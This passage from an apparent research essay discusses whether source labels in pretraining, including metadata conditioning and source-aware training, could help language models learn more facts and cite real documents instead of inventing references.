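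Fan and colleagues also cite Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) as evidence that labels speed up learning. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on artificial biographies mixed with a large amount of junk. The junk made the models store much less of the useful information, and marking the useful text with a domain name recovered much of the loss. This supports the idea that labels help models learn more from useful text than from junk. But the junk consisted of rarely repeated facts about other made-up people, not false information about the people in the useful text. The study also measured how many facts the models stored, not how often they invented a source.

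If labels help a model learn more true facts, they might reduce invented references, because a model that recalls the right paper is less likely to make one up. Labels could also help the model distinguish unreliable text from the rest. Researchers could separate these effects by running the ideal experiment from the first section both with and without labels.

### Naming the document behind a fact

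MeCo trains a model to predict a text from its source. Citation requires the reverse, producing the source from a claim. Fan and colleagues came closer to this by putting the label after the document and training the model to predict it. Appending the full URL barely changed the average score (46.8, compared with 46.7 without labels), though free-form descriptions of topic and format raised it to 47.3. These scores measure general ability, so they don't show whether the model got better at naming sources.

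According to Fan and colleagues, source-aware training (Khalifa and colleagues, 2024) attaches an identifier to each document in a short stage after pretraining, so that the model can cite the documents it learned from. Khalifa and colleagues compared identifiers at the beginning of a document, at the end and repeated throughout. The position probably matters, because an identifier at the end trains the model to predict the source from the text.

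With this kind of training, a model that had learned the Kopponen quote could cite the article that contained it. The quote would still be false, but the citation would be honest in that the article exists and contains the quote, and a reader could see that it came from a site with a poor record. If the model had made up the quote itself, there would be no article to cite.

The model might still invent a plausible identifier that matches no document, just as models invent DOIs. But a developer can check identifiers against the complete list of documents in the training data, and any that are missing from it are certainly invented. Checking a reference against an academic database is less conclusive, because a missing reference may be real but obscure.
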